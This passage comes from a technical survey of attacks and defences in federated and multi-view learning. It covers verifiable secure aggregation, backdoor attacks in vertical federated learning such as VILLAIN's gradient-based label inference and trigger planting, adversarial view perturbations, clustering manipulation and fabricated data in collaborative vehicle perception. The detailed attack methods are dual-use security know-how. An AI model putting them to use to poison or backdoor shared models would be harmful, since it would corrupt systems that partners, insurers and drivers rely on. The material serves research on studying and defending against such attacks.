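Two other systems of this kind are EIFFeL (2022) and ACORN (2023), which comes in two versions. The table, based on the comparison by Ma and colleagues in the Armadillo paper, shows how an ordinary client's computation grows with the number of clients $n$, the length of the update $\ell$ and, for Armadillo, the committee size $C$.

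| System | What it can check | Client's computation | Rounds of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EIFFeL | any condition on one update | $\ell n^2$ | 4 |
| RoFL | size | $\ell \log n$ | 6 |
| ACORN-detect | size | $\ell \log n$ | 7 |
| ACORN-robust | size | $\ell \log n + \log^2 n$ | usually at most 9 to 13 |
| Armadillo | size | $\ell + C$ | 3 |

In EIFFeL, all the other clients help check each update, so with ten times as many clients, each client does 100 times as much work. RoFL and ACORN-detect have to abandon the sum when they detect a cheater, according to Ma and colleagues, which would let one malicious client block training. ACORN-robust and Armadillo remove the cheater and continue.

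On a single thread of an Apple M4 processor, an Armadillo client needed about 1.1 seconds of computation for an update of roughly 1,000 numbers and 15 seconds for 16,000. The client used nearly all of that time to produce proofs. For the 16,000-number update, it took 7.9 seconds to prove that the update's overall length and largest entry were within limits, and ACORN needs the same two proofs. The client used most of the remaining time to prove that it had encrypted the update correctly.

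An Armadillo client does about 1.6 times as much computation as an ACORN-robust client, but Armadillo finishes much sooner. In simulations with 1,000 clients, it took 37 to 55 seconds to compute a sum, compared with at least 203 to 341 seconds for ACORN-robust. Most of the difference is waiting time. A protocol that can lose 10% of its clients in total can lose 3.3% in each of three rounds but only 1.1% in each of nine, so with nine rounds the server must wait longer for slow clients in each round. The comparison is partly an estimate because ACORN-robust's designers never implemented it.

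The models in these tests are small. One of the digit-reading networks in the 2018 attack on Krum had 80,000 parameters, five times as many as the largest update tested. If computing time keeps growing in proportion to the length of the update, a client training a model with a million parameters would need about 15 minutes per round on the same processor. Ma and colleagues exclude large language models from Armadillo's scope.

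Size proofs also make it harder to guarantee privacy against a malicious server. Armadillo assumes that the server follows the protocol and only tries to learn what it can from the messages, which excludes a server that sends clients different models. RoFL and ACORN-detect claim privacy against a malicious server, but Ma and colleagues argue that the usual proof can't support this claim. The proof relies on a simulator that changes a client's secret value after the client has sent its message. A client that proves something about its masked update has already committed to the value, so the simulator can't change it. The earlier papers therefore did not prove their protocols secure against a malicious server, though such a protocol may still be possible.

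### What a size limit cannot catch

Honest updates usually shrink as training proceeds, so a fixed limit on their size becomes looser. Lycklama and colleagues have clients report the size of their updates and set the limit at 1.5 times the median. The clients don't have to prove that their reports are true, because the median tolerates false values from almost half of them.

A proof of size doesn't show how a client computed its update, so it can't stop the small coordinated errors described earlier or backdoor attacks sustained over many rounds. Lycklama and colleagues tested one malicious client in every round, out of 30 clients for handwritten digits and 40 for photographs. Backdoors for common inputs, such as green cars, stayed below 10% success. A backdoor for rare European-style sevens reached 50% after 75 rounds, and one for Southwest Airlines planes reached 50% after 500.

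Attacks on common inputs also succeeded more than 50% of the time when malicious clients made up 27% of each round's clients for the digits and 50% for the photographs. With the size limit in place, attackers who wrote their updates directly did only modestly better than those who trained on poisoned data. Lycklama and colleagues argue that no size limit can block backdoors for rare inputs without also preventing the model from learning rare examples from honest clients.

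### Richer checks

Newer designs check more than an update's size. *ByzSFL* (2025) adapts FLTrust, which weights each update by its similarity to the server's own update. In ByzSFL, each client computes its own weight, which is fast because it has direct access to its update, and proves that the weight is correct. *SLVR* (2025) uses secure computation to test each update's size and its accuracy on other clients' validation data.

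*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) lets the server see every client's update so that it can combine them with a robust rule. Clients or outside auditors can use a public bulletin board to verify that the server combined the updates as promised. This might suit a group of hospitals that trust a central party to see their updates but want proof that it hasn't altered the result.

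In NOMAI, each client splits its data into shares and gives them to a committee of other clients. The committee jointly computes the gradient without seeing the data, so clients don't compute their own updates. This takes each client less than 0.7 seconds per training step on handwritten digits, even with protection against malicious participants, and Sun and colleagues report that the system supports more than a million users. It requires an honest majority, and a cheater can still stop the computation.

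NOMAI also hides the model's parameters from the clients, which should hinder attacks such as XFED and PoisonedFL that depend on reading the global model every round. A malicious client can still supply false data, and the committee will correctly compute a gradient from it.

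## A party that supplies only some of the features

In the insurance example from the first section, an insurer judges applicants' risk with help from a healthcare centre and a maker of wearable devices. Zhao and colleagues use this example to introduce BVBench, an August 2026 benchmark for backdoors in vertical federated learning. A dishonest device maker could use a backdoor to get the insurer to accept applicants it would otherwise reject.

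### One applicant's record

Before training, the parties work out which customers they have in common, for instance with private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that doesn't reveal the other customers. Training on one applicant's record then goes like this:

1. The insurer sends the applicant's ID to both passive parties.
2. Each party runs its own data on the applicant through its own network and returns an embedding.
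3. The insurer joins the embeddings, and its classifier estimates the risk.
4. The insurer compares the estimate with the correct answer and updates the classifier.
5. It sends each party the gradient of the loss with respect to that party's embedding, and the party uses this to update its network.

When someone new applies, the insurer repeats the first three steps. It has no correct answer yet, so it sends no gradient.

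Suppose each embedding is a single number, $a$ from the device maker and $b$ from the healthcare centre. The insurer's classifier computes $z = 2a + b$ and turns it into a probability of high risk, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For an applicant with $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, $z$ is 1.6 and $p$ is 83%. The device maker receives the gradient $2(p - y)$, where $y$ is 1 for a high-risk applicant and 0 for a low-risk one. If this applicant is high risk, the gradient is −0.34. If not, it is 1.66, which is larger in magnitude because the prediction was much further off.

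The device maker controls part of the classifier's input, both in training and in every later prediction. But it can't see the classifier, the other party's embeddings or, most importantly, the labels. A malicious client in horizontal federated learning can label green cars "bird", but a passive party like the device maker can't change any labels. If it added a trigger to a high-risk applicant's embedding during training, the classifier would learn to associate the trigger with high risk. To make the classifier associate the trigger with low risk, the device maker has to find applicants who really are low risk and add the trigger to their embeddings.

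### Two ways to infer the labels

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VILLAIN*, showed how to do this with a single labelled record. The attacker takes part honestly for a while and notes the gradient $g_i$ that it receives for record $i$. The next time that record comes up, it sends the embedding of its known low-risk applicant instead and receives a new gradient, $\hat g_i$. It infers that record $i$ is low risk if

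$$\frac{\|\hat g_i\|}{\|g_i\|} \le \theta \quad \text{and} \quad \|g_i\| \le \mu$$

where $\theta$ and $\mu$ are thresholds. A small ratio means that the swap hardly increased the classifier's error. The second condition limits the choice to records that the classifier already handled well. If the known applicant's embedding is −1.0, the insurer's classifier gives these results:

| Applicant | $a$ | $b$ | Gradient size | After the swap | Ratio |
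| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 1.66 | 4.95 |
| Low risk | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

In this tiny model, the sign of the gradient would be enough to separate the two groups. The signs are much harder to interpret with long embeddings and a deeper classifier, so VILLAIN uses only the gradient's size.

Swapping every record would disturb training, so the attacker trains a small classifier to pick the most promising ones. In the CIFAR-10 test, it picked 14 in each batch of 128. The attacker also varies the embedding it swaps in, because the server might notice identical ones.

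The attacker then adds a trigger to the embeddings of the records it has identified. It chooses the entries that vary most between records, where a small change is least conspicuous, and adds the repeating pattern

$$\beta\,(+\delta, +\delta, -\delta, -\delta, \dots)$$

where $\delta$ is the average standard deviation of those entries and $\beta$ is 0.4 by default. During training it randomly drops parts of the pattern and varies its strength, so that the classifier doesn't come to depend on an exact copy. Later, it adds the full pattern to the embedding of any applicant it wants the insurer to accept.

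When two parties each held half of every CIFAR-10 picture, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time after poisoning 1% of the records. With 16 parties, the attacker supplied only a sixteenth of the classifier's input, and the attack succeeded 23.6% of the time. The accuracy of the attacker's label guesses also fell, from 96% to 65%. The server can add noise to the gradients, but Bai and colleagues found that noise strong enough to hinder label inference also reduced the model's accuracy.

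Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, describe an attack that works without using the gradients. Several malicious parties pool some of their features before training starts, and they know the labels of less than 1% of the records. Each party trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses records into a few numbers and can generate new ones. An extra term in the loss pulls the compressed versions of known target-class records together and pushes other records away. A classifier then identifies likely target-class records, and the parties choose the final list by majority vote.

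During training, the attackers replace some of these records with generated ones and put the trigger in the raw data. The generated records vary while the trigger stays much the same, which encourages the server's model to rely on the trigger. Lee and colleagues report a success rate about 30% higher than that of earlier attacks on image data. Adding noise to the gradients can't prevent the attackers from inferring labels, because they have already done so. However, their own features have to predict the label fairly well, and step counts might not predict insurance risk that well.

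### Replacing the embedding at prediction

A passive party may not need a trigger, because the active party asks it for an embedding at every prediction. In *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the attacker trains honestly and keeps its embeddings. It uses one labelled example of each class to sort the embeddings into clusters and find the centre of the target class. At prediction time, it sends that centre instead of the real embedding. It first multiplies the centre by a factor slightly above the ratio of honest to malicious parties, so that the honest parties don't outweigh it, and adds a little noise so that its messages differ.

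In the insurance example, sending −1.0 instead of 0.6 lowers the estimated probability of high risk from 83% to 17%. Multiplying the −1.0 by 1.5 before sending it lowers the probability to 7%.

With four passive parties, the attack succeeded between 85% and 94% of the time on four image datasets. On CINIC-10, another collection of small photographs, it succeeded 54% of the time with 32 parties. Liu and colleagues call it a backdoor, but it plants nothing in the model. It is closer to altering one view of a trained multi-view system, so defences that look for poisoned training data will not detect it.

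They also proposed a countermeasure in which the active party records the length of the longest embedding that each party sent in training and later rejects anything longer. This cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 0.1% on handwritten digits, but only from 85% to 36% on CIFAR-10 and from 89% to 63% on CINIC-10, where legitimate embeddings vary more in length.

### Nine attacks under the same settings

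Published success rates for VILLAIN on CIFAR-10 vary widely. Bai and colleagues reported 98.6% with four parties. Two papers on defences, *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) and *ProtoGuard-SL* (Shui, Jin and colleagues, 2026), reported 87% and 92%, also with four parties. Liu and colleagues measured 8% with four passive parties. The tests used different networks and training settings, and in Liu and colleagues' test each party received a random selection of the features.

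BVBench runs nine attacks and eight defences under common settings. In five of its datasets, the features come from naturally separate sources. Satellite has images from 16 parties, KUHAR has records of human activities, PTB-XL has heart recordings, Vehicle has sensor data on passing vehicles, and NUSWIDE has features of web images. BVBench also includes CIFAR-10, with each picture cut in two, for comparison with earlier work.

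The first row of the table gives the baseline, the score of a model that ignores the trigger. For each true class, including the target class, Zhao and colleagues compute the share of attacked records that receive the target answer, and then average the shares. If each of $C$ classes is the target in turn, the baseline is about $1/C$, because every record receives exactly one of the $C$ answers. All figures in the table are percentages, and the years distinguish two attacks with the same name.

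| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUSWIDE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger ignored | 10.0 | 25.0 | 5.6 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| BackSplitVFL | 88.0 | 100.0 | 72.1 | 98.8 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| LMP | 92.0 | 69.4 | 36.4 | 58.3 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| PMP | 49.6 | 29.8 | 42.5 | 32.9 | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| HijackVFL | 64.1 | 38.9 | 7.8 | 28.8 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| BadVFL (2023) | 57.2 | 26.2 | 6.8 | 73.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
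| LFBA | 26.3 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 98.4 |
| BAEVFL | 68.1 | 27.5 | 5.6 | 27.9 | 33.3 | 70.0 |
| BadVFL (2024) | 15.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 20.4 | 36.6 | 49.9 |
| VILLAIN | 10.0 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 40.9 | 55.3 |

Three attacks stayed below 30% on CIFAR-10, and VILLAIN had no effect there. Five exceeded 90% on NUSWIDE, including LFBA, which reached only 26% on CIFAR-10. BackSplitVFL did best overall. It and LMP assume the attacker knows several labelled records of the target class, while VILLAIN needs only one, so part of their lead may come from the extra labelled records.

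Some attacks also damaged the model. VILLAIN reduced ordinary accuracy on KUHAR from 62.9% to 12.4%, which would be hard to miss. (BVBench measures accuracy with macro-F1, a score that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.)

Success also depends on which class the attacker targets. On Satellite, almost every attack did best when the target was the most common class. A model probably tends to predict the common class when its confidence is low, and the attacker has more records of that class to attach the trigger to. When BackSplitVFL targeted all four classes at once, it succeeded every time for the most common one and never for the others. Reporting only one target class can therefore make an attack look much stronger than it is on average. The insurance example would suit an attacker well, since there are only two classes and most applicants are presumably low risk.

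LFBA failed on Satellite even when Zhao and colleagues gave it all the true labels. On Vehicle, a 20% drop in label quality could lower its success by more than 25%. Success can also depend on when training stops. In one run on Vehicle, BAEVFL's success fell from 100% to 0% in a single pass over the data and was back at 100% two passes later.

### When a party knows the task

Zhao and colleagues go further and say that no existing attack is feasible in practice. The attacker they consider realistic has no labels and doesn't know how many classes there are or what they mean, because the active party doesn't have to tell it. All nine attacks need some of this information. Chen, Yang and colleagues had already objected in *A Practical Clean-Label Backdoor Attack with Limited Information in Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) that label inference requires a lot of extra information that attackers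 can't easily get.

The claim is true of an attacker with no prior knowledge, but many partners will have some. Liu and colleagues assume that parties agree on the purpose of the training and typically share a few examples beforehand. In the insurance example, the device maker knows that its partner sells insurance and can guess why the insurer is asking about applicants. A healthcare centre would normally have to know the purpose before using patients' data. The device maker could also easily get one labelled record if an employee has a policy with the insurer and knows its terms.

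A partner's ignorance of the task is more plausible when the partner is a data broker with many customers, or when the task has many classes whose meaning isn't obvious from the active party's business. An active party can make the task harder to guess by telling its partners little, but it would be risky to make this the main defence.

An attacker might also wait until after training to learn what the classes mean. Zhao and colleagues outline an attack in which the attacker groups training records that seem to belong to the same class, plants a different trigger for each group, and later tries each trigger to see which prediction it produces. The attacker needs to see some predictions to do this, and Bai and colleagues note that the server may return them to users. A device maker, for example, could have an acquaintance apply for a policy. No attack in the benchmark works this way yet, and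 BackSplitVFL's failure on three of Satellite's four classes suggests that planting many triggers at once is hard, though an attacker would need only two triggers when there are two classes.

### Checking one party against the others

The active party can't take the median of the embeddings, because each describes different features. Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted the trimmed mean and MultiKrum to this setting in *SecureSplit* and found that both gave limited protection. If the active party excludes a suspected attacker, the remaining parties usually have to train a new model, because the classifier needs an embedding from every party.

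It can check whether the embeddings fit together. In VFLIP, the server trains a network on embeddings from the last pass over the training data to predict one party's embedding from another's. At prediction time, it computes for each pair of parties

$$s_{j \to i} = \|\hat h_{j \to i} - h_i\|$$

where $h_i$ is the embedding from party $i$ and $\hat h_{j \to i}$ is the prediction of it from party $j$'s embedding. If this distance is more than about two standard deviations above its average in training, party $j$ votes against party $i$. The server removes any embedding with votes from more than half the total number of parties. It then uses the same network to rebuild the full set of embeddings from those that remain.

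This works because the attacker could attach the trigger only to target-class records during training. When the trigger later appears on a high-risk applicant, the device maker's embedding no longer fits the healthcare centre's. With four parties, all three others must vote against the attacker to remove it. With two, neither can be removed, because removal takes more than one vote and each party can receive at most one.

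Cho and colleagues report that VFLIP reduced attack success from 84.4% to 7.6% on average. With one attacker among four parties, it lowered accuracy by two to three points. Shui and colleagues later found that attacks succeeded 27% to 39% of the time against VFLIP, and that accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points. VFLIP could also defend against the attack without a trigger, in which the attacker also sends an embedding that doesn't fit the others, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

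Zhao and colleagues object that VFLIP and the three other specialised defences in BVBench rely on clean reference embeddings, which the active party may not have. The objection only partly applies to VFLIP, which Cho and colleagues trained on embeddings that included the attacker's poisoned ones, so it needs no separate clean set. But it relies on the attacker not having shown the trigger alongside other classes. When Cho and colleagues tested an attacker who did this in the last pass, the backdoor became much weaker before VFLIP failed.

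Two defences from 2026 that are not in the benchmark filter the training data instead. SecureSplit transforms the embeddings to exaggerate small differences and discards those far from the median. ProtoGuard-SL uses the server's labels to compute a median embedding for each class, then discards records whose similarities to all of these medians are unusual for their class. Shui and colleagues report attack success of 3% to 8%. At the default setting, the filter discards about half the records in every class, though accuracy was no lower than without a defence. Both methods need most embeddings to be unpoisoned, and neither can stop a party that attacks only after training.

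A much simpler check also does well in BVBench. Zhao and colleagues compared the largest entry in each embedding with the largest entries seen in training. This separated attacked records from clean ones almost perfectly when an attack succeeded often, but did only slightly better than guessing when the success rate was below 20%. BackSplitVFL caps its embeddings at the largest values found in clean ones, but few clean embeddings come close to that cap, so the attacked ones still stood out. A weaker trigger would be harder to spot but might also succeed less often.

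### A blocked attack can still leave a wrong answer

If the insurer discards the device maker's false embedding, it also loses the real information. In the numerical example, the healthcare centre's 0.4 alone gives a 60% probability of high risk, compared with 83% from both parties. Had the centre's number been slightly below zero, the insurer would have accepted the applicant even though it detected the attack. Rebuilding the missing embedding from the healthcare centre's data can't recover information that only the device maker had.

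BVBench therefore also measures accuracy on attacked records. The table shows some of the results for two datasets, as percentages averaged over all nine attacks. GBD and VFLMonitor are other defences designed for vertical federated learning. Gradient noise is a general method that adds noise to what the active party sends back.

| Defence | Vehicle: ordinary accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy under attack | NUSWIDE: ordinary accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy under attack |
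| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.7 | 73.7 | 35.7 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 49.4 |
| VFLIP | 22.4 | 33.6 | 21.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| VFLMonitor | 62.5 | 29.0 | 31.8 | 76.7 | 60.1 | 73.2 |
| GBD | 81.1 | 37.6 | 32.1 | 74.0 | 71.8 | 47.9 |
| Gradient noise | 82.7 | 57.2 | 53.7 | 75.9 | 54.4 | 71.6 |

On Vehicle, GBD reduced attack success almost to 33.3%, the rate for a model that ignores the trigger. However, the model's score on attacked records was 32.1%, slightly lower than with no defence. The model therefore still gave wrong answers, even though the attacker mostly failed to get the answer it wanted.

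VFLIP's results on NUSWIDE look like those of a model that gives every record the same answer. Its accuracy is identical with and without an attack, and attack success is exactly 50%. VFLIP lost only a few points of accuracy in its original tests, so its settings may not have suited these datasets.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no defence preserves accuracy, stops attacks and restores correct answers at once. Gradient noise came close on NUSWIDE, with 54.4% attack success against a 50% baseline and 71.6% accuracy on attacked records. But on Satellite, the same noise reduced ordinary accuracy from 63.7% to 41.0%.

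## Altered views at the time of use

A passive party can put any numbers into an embedding, but many attackers have less freedom. For instance, someone who tampers with a camera image usually wants the change to be too small for people to notice. How much harm such a change does depends on how many views the attacker can alter and how the model combines them.

### One picture out of twelve

Sun and Sun (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models*, attacked a network that recognises 3D shapes from twelve pictures, taken by virtual cameras every 30 degrees around the object. The network's first layers turn each picture into a list of features. For each feature, the network keeps only the largest value across the twelve pictures. Its last layers use the combined list to choose among 40 kinds of object.

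Keeping each feature's largest value across the pictures makes it hard for an attacker to hide a feature but not to add one. Suppose a feature that responds to chair legs has the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in three of the pictures. If an attacker lowers the 0.9 to 0, the combined value drops only to 0.8. But if a feature that responds to wings is 0.1 in every picture and the attacker raises it to 0.7 in one, the combined value becomes 0.7, and the other pictures can't lower it.

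Sun and Sun tried two attacks. The first suits an attacker who can't inspect the twelve-picture network. It alters each picture to fool an ordinary network trained on that camera position alone, in the hope that the same changes fool the larger network too. The second attack uses the gradient of the whole model. To change view $v$, it starts from the original picture $x^v$ and repeats the step

$$x^v_{(i)} = \mathrm{Clip}\left\{x^v_{(i-1)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^v}\right)\right\}$$

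where $J$ is the loss and

$$\mathrm{Clip}\{z\} = \min\left\{255,\; x^v+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x^v-\epsilon,\; z\}\right\}$$

Each step moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. Clipping keeps each pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value and inside the valid range. With $\epsilon = 10$, $\alpha = 2$ and five steps, a pixel that starts at 100 can reach 110, but one that starts at 250 stops at 255.

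The network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 94.5%. The table gives the largest losses in percentage points.

| Pictures altered | Attack built on single-view networks | Attack on the whole model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| All twelve | 31.1 | 62.6 |

Changing one picture made the network misclassify at most about 25 more of the 2,468 test shapes. Changing the seven most important pictures lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points or more, and changing all twelve with the stronger attack lowered it to just over 30%.

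Sun and Sun conclude that multi-view models are more robust than single-view ones. They compare the 31 points in the first column with the 58 to 69 points that single-view networks lost when attacked directly, but the attack in the first column targeted other networks. When the attacker used the twelve-picture network's own gradient, that network lost about as much as the single-view networks did. Its advantage over them is that the attacker has to reach many pictures, which is a real obstacle if they come from separate cameras.

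The one-picture results may also understate the danger. The network keeps only the largest value of each feature across the pictures, so features on which another picture has a higher value don't contribute to a picture's gradient. The gradient therefore doesn't show when a slight increase in such a feature would lift it above the other pictures' values. One large step also did about as much damage as up to 100 small ones. Small steps normally work much better, so a more careful search might find more damaging alterations.

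### One description out of three

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks*, found far greater damage from a single altered view. One of their datasets, PIE, consists of 680 photographs of 68 people's faces. Its three views are lists of features computed from each photograph, which describe brightness, local texture, and patterns at different scales and angles. The attack picked one view at random and altered it in ten small steps. These are some of the accuracies on PIE:

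| Method | No attack | One view altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PDF | 90.9% | 11.3% |
| TMC | 91.9% | 17.8% |
| ECML | 93.7% | 41.6% |
| TMNR | 89.7% | 73.7% |
| RDML | 97.8% | 89.0% |

RDML is Wang and colleagues' own method. The test set had only 136 photographs, and some results varied a lot between runs. But the gap between 11% and 89% is much too large to be due to chance.

Most older methods estimate how reliable each view is and give more weight to the views that seem certain, so an attacker can mislead them by making one view produce a confident but wrong prediction. Under attack, ECML's accuracy fell by more than half, and its estimated uncertainty also fell.

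TMC and RDML both combine views with Dempster's rule, which shows how this happens. For each of $K$ classes, a view supplies an amount of evidence $e_k$ that is zero or more. The method turns this into a belief $b_k$ for each class and an uncertainty $u$:

$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = K + \sum_k e_k$$

It then combines two views as follows, where $M$ adds up the products of their beliefs in different classes:

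$$b_k = \frac{b_k^1 b_k^2 + b_k^1 u^2 + b_k^2 u^1}{1-M}, \qquad u = \frac{u^1u^2}{1-M}$$

The superscripts 1 and 2 stand for the two views.

Two unaltered views can outweigh an altered one only if the altered view's confidence is limited. Suppose there are two possible people, and two unaltered views each supply 8 units of evidence for the right one. Each view then has a belief of 0.8 in the right person and an uncertainty of 0.2, and combining them raises the belief to 0.96. If an altered third view supplies 38 units for the wrong person, the combined belief is still higher for the right person, at 0.55 to 0.43. If it supplies 98 units, the belief is higher for the wrong person, at 0.66 to 0.32.

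### How RDML separates and reweights evidence

RDML tries to repair a view before combining it with the others:

1. It first trains an evidence network on a mix of clean and altered examples, with a penalty when the views' predictions differ. It then freezes this network.
2. The frozen network's evidence determines a score between 0 and 1 for each feature. RDML uses the scores to split every feature into a clean part and a suspect part. A feature of 0.6 with a score of 0.9 becomes 0.54 and 0.06.
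3. A second small network tries to turn the suspect part into something useful, and RDML adds the result to the clean part.
4. RDML runs the frozen network on the repaired features and gives less weight to those that still look unreliable.
5. It extracts evidence from each view again and combines the views with Dempster's rule.

Wang and colleagues also removed these parts one at a time. On PIE with one altered view, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 87.8% without the reweighting in step 4 and to 82.8% without the repair in step 3. Without the pretrained network, which also disables the reweighting, it fell to 51.6%. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from training on attacks. But such training alone doesn't explain RDML's lead, because training PDF on altered examples raised its accuracy under attack only to 49.9%.

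Without the separation in step 2, accuracy was 5.4%, lower than for most of the undefended methods. Removing this step probably broke the model, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the separation helps. On a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, removing it lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

One result casts doubt on the 89%. When Wang and colleagues roughly tripled the permitted change, from 8/255 to 0.1, RDML's accuracy on PIE rose to 94.3%. They credit the pretraining, but a larger limit allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't get weaker. More likely, the ten-step search failed to find the most harmful changes. RDML's accuracy could be much lower against an attack designed for it, as with the aggregation rules that failed against adaptive attacks.

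### Whether redundancy explains the contrast

The number of views probably explains part of the contrast between the two studies, since eleven good pictures can make up for a bad one more easily than two good descriptions can. The PIE results show that it doesn't explain all of it. PDF and TMNR had the same three views and were about equally accurate without an attack, but under attack one kept 11% accuracy and the other 74%.

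The number of views does not predict the damage on the other datasets either. On two datasets with five views each, PDF fell from 43.8% to 11.6% (a set of web images) and from 93.3% to 59.5% (a small set of photographs). Redundancy provides the information needed to correct a false view, but whether a model uses that information depends on how it combines its views. Neither study measured the effect of redundancy alone, which would require training one method on three, six and twelve views of the same objects and altering a single view each time.

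The attacker in the PIE test also has unusual access. All three views come from the same photograph, so altering the photograph would change all of them. To change only the texture features, an attacker needs access to the system after it has computed them. Attacks on one view are more realistic when the views come from separate sensors or organisations.

Another option is to compare the views directly. Duan and colleagues give a view less weight the more uncertain it is and the more it conflicts with the others, as when a room looks like a bathroom in one view and a bedroom in another. This should help when most views are unaltered. But when there are only two views, each conflicts equally with the other, so any difference in their weights comes from uncertainty alone, and an attacker can lower the uncertainty of the altered view.

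### Clustering has no labels to correct it

Clustering sorts objects into groups without labelled examples. Multiple kernel k-means, for instance, gives each view a weight and groups objects that lie close together in the weighted combination of views. Most versions choose both the weights and the groups to make the members of each group as close as possible.

*Robust Multiple Kernel k-means Clustering using Min-Max Optimization* (Bang, Yu and Wu, 2019) showed that adding meaningless features to a view can make such methods ignore that view. Suppose there are three groups. View A separates group 1 from the rest and view B separates group 3, so finding all three groups requires both views. The method first scales the views to have the same total variance. If A has four useful features and an attacker adds four random ones, the useful ones count only half as much as before.

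The first attempt at grouping then relies mostly on B. The members of these groups are widely spread in A, so the method lowers A's weight, which makes the next attempt rely on B even more. The method may end up unable to tell groups 1 and 2 apart. The attacker hasn't changed any of the original data, and the wrong groups look tidy by the method's own measure. The owner of a classifier could at least notice a drop in accuracy on labelled examples.

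Bang and colleagues reverse the choice of weights. Their method gives more weight to a view that the current groups explain badly:

$$\theta_v = \frac{g_v}{\sqrt{g_1^2 + \dots + g_m^2}}$$

Here $g_v$ is the variation in view $v$ that the current groups leave unexplained, and $m$ is the number of views. If the groups leave 0.6 unexplained in A and 0.2 in B, the weights are 0.95 and 0.32, so A counts for more in the next attempt. In simulations, this worked better than the existing methods it was compared with. But no grouping can explain a view that is all noise, so the rule would give such a view a large weight. It suits cases where every view is known to contain something useful, which is hard to guarantee when the views come from strangers.

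Noise can also do harm without an attacker. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2024) warn in *Investigating and Mitigating the Side Effects of Noisy Views* that noisy views can seriously worsen clustering. Their remedy gives each view its own parameters and allows the groupings to differ between views.

In *Adversarially Robust Deep Multi-View Clustering*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) presented what they describe as the first attack on deep multi-view clustering, which uses neural networks to group data. The attacker trains a network to produce small changes that alter both the description of each view and the combined description. Huang (2024) explains in slides about the work that the attack targets both because changes to the separate descriptions may leave the combined one intact, while an attack on the combined description may affect only some of the views.

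This definition suits an attacker who can alter every view, whereas a participant with a single view would care only about the combined result. Huang and colleagues defend against such attacks by training on altered examples and limiting how much information about an altered input reaches the final grouping. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Kernel Clustering* describes an attack that uses reinforcement learning and requires no knowledge of how the clustering method works.

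### Federated clustering trusts its participants

In federated multi-view clustering, each client often holds one view of the same objects. Recent methods give clients a lot of influence over the result and mostly assume that clients are honest.

Chao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Incomplete Multi-view Clustering with Globally Fused Graph Guidance*, have each client send features for every object, along with a weight that the client computes itself. The weight is the silhouette, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when an object is much closer to its own group than to any other:

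$$w_i = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i), b(i)\}}$$

Here $a(i)$ is the average distance from object $i$ to the rest of its group, and $b(i)$ is the average distance to the nearest other group. The server multiplies each client's similarities between objects by these weights, averages the results, and links each object to its most similar neighbours. It also groups the combined features and sends the groups back as pseudo-labels, which the clients treat as correct answers.

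Suppose two honest clients each find a similarity of 0.9 between an object and its true neighbour, with a weight of 0.4. Together they contribute 0.72 to that link. A malicious third client can report a similarity of 1 to the wrong object with a weight of 1, and the server will rank the wrong object first. The client doesn't have to lie about the weight. If it sends invented features that form tight, well-separated groups, the silhouettes really are close to 1, so recomputing them on the server wouldn't help. The honest clients would then learn the false groups from the pseudo-labels.

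*Communication-Efficient Federated Multi-View Clustering via View-Aware Quantization* (Ardif, Ayache and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes a trusted server. Its method saves bandwidth by sending important views with more precision, and each client reports how important its own view is. If three clients share 24 bits per number and report equal scores, each gets 8 bits. If one claims to be four times as important as each of the others, it gets 16 bits and leaves them 4 each, so each of their numbers can take only 16 values instead of 256. A client could therefore degrade the other views without falsifying its own data.

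The privacy measures in this field are not designed to detect altered data. *FedHK-MVFC* (Sinaga, 2025), for example, combines secure aggregation with differential privacy to protect patients' records. This limits what others can learn about a hospital's data, but it doesn't establish that the data are genuine. The test used 10,000 synthetic patients from two hospitals, and with only two participants, no majority can outvote a dishonest one.

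Ardif and colleagues test compression, and Chao and colleagues test missing and unevenly divided data, but neither set of experiments includes a malicious client. Chao and colleagues' method kept 95.2% accuracy on handwritten digits when half the objects lacked some views, compared with 97.6% on complete data, which shows that the six views of the digits overlap a good deal. But the missing entries are marked, so the method can fill them in from the others. It would have no such marks to identify false entries.

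### Cars that share what they see

Researchers have studied false views from other participants much more thoroughly for cars. A car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can't detect what is behind a lorry, so nearby cars can send the car their own measurements or the features their networks compute from them. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who controls one of these nearby cars. Checking the sender's identity doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker's car is a legitimate participant.

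The attacker has little time, since a lidar produces a new scan about every tenth of a second. It also doesn't know what the other cars will report in that scan. For both reasons, it prepares each false message from the previous scan. In simulated traffic, the attacks made an object appear or disappear at a chosen place more than 86% of the time. In tests with three real vehicles running Baidu's Apollo driving software, they triggered hazards such as hard braking and collisions.

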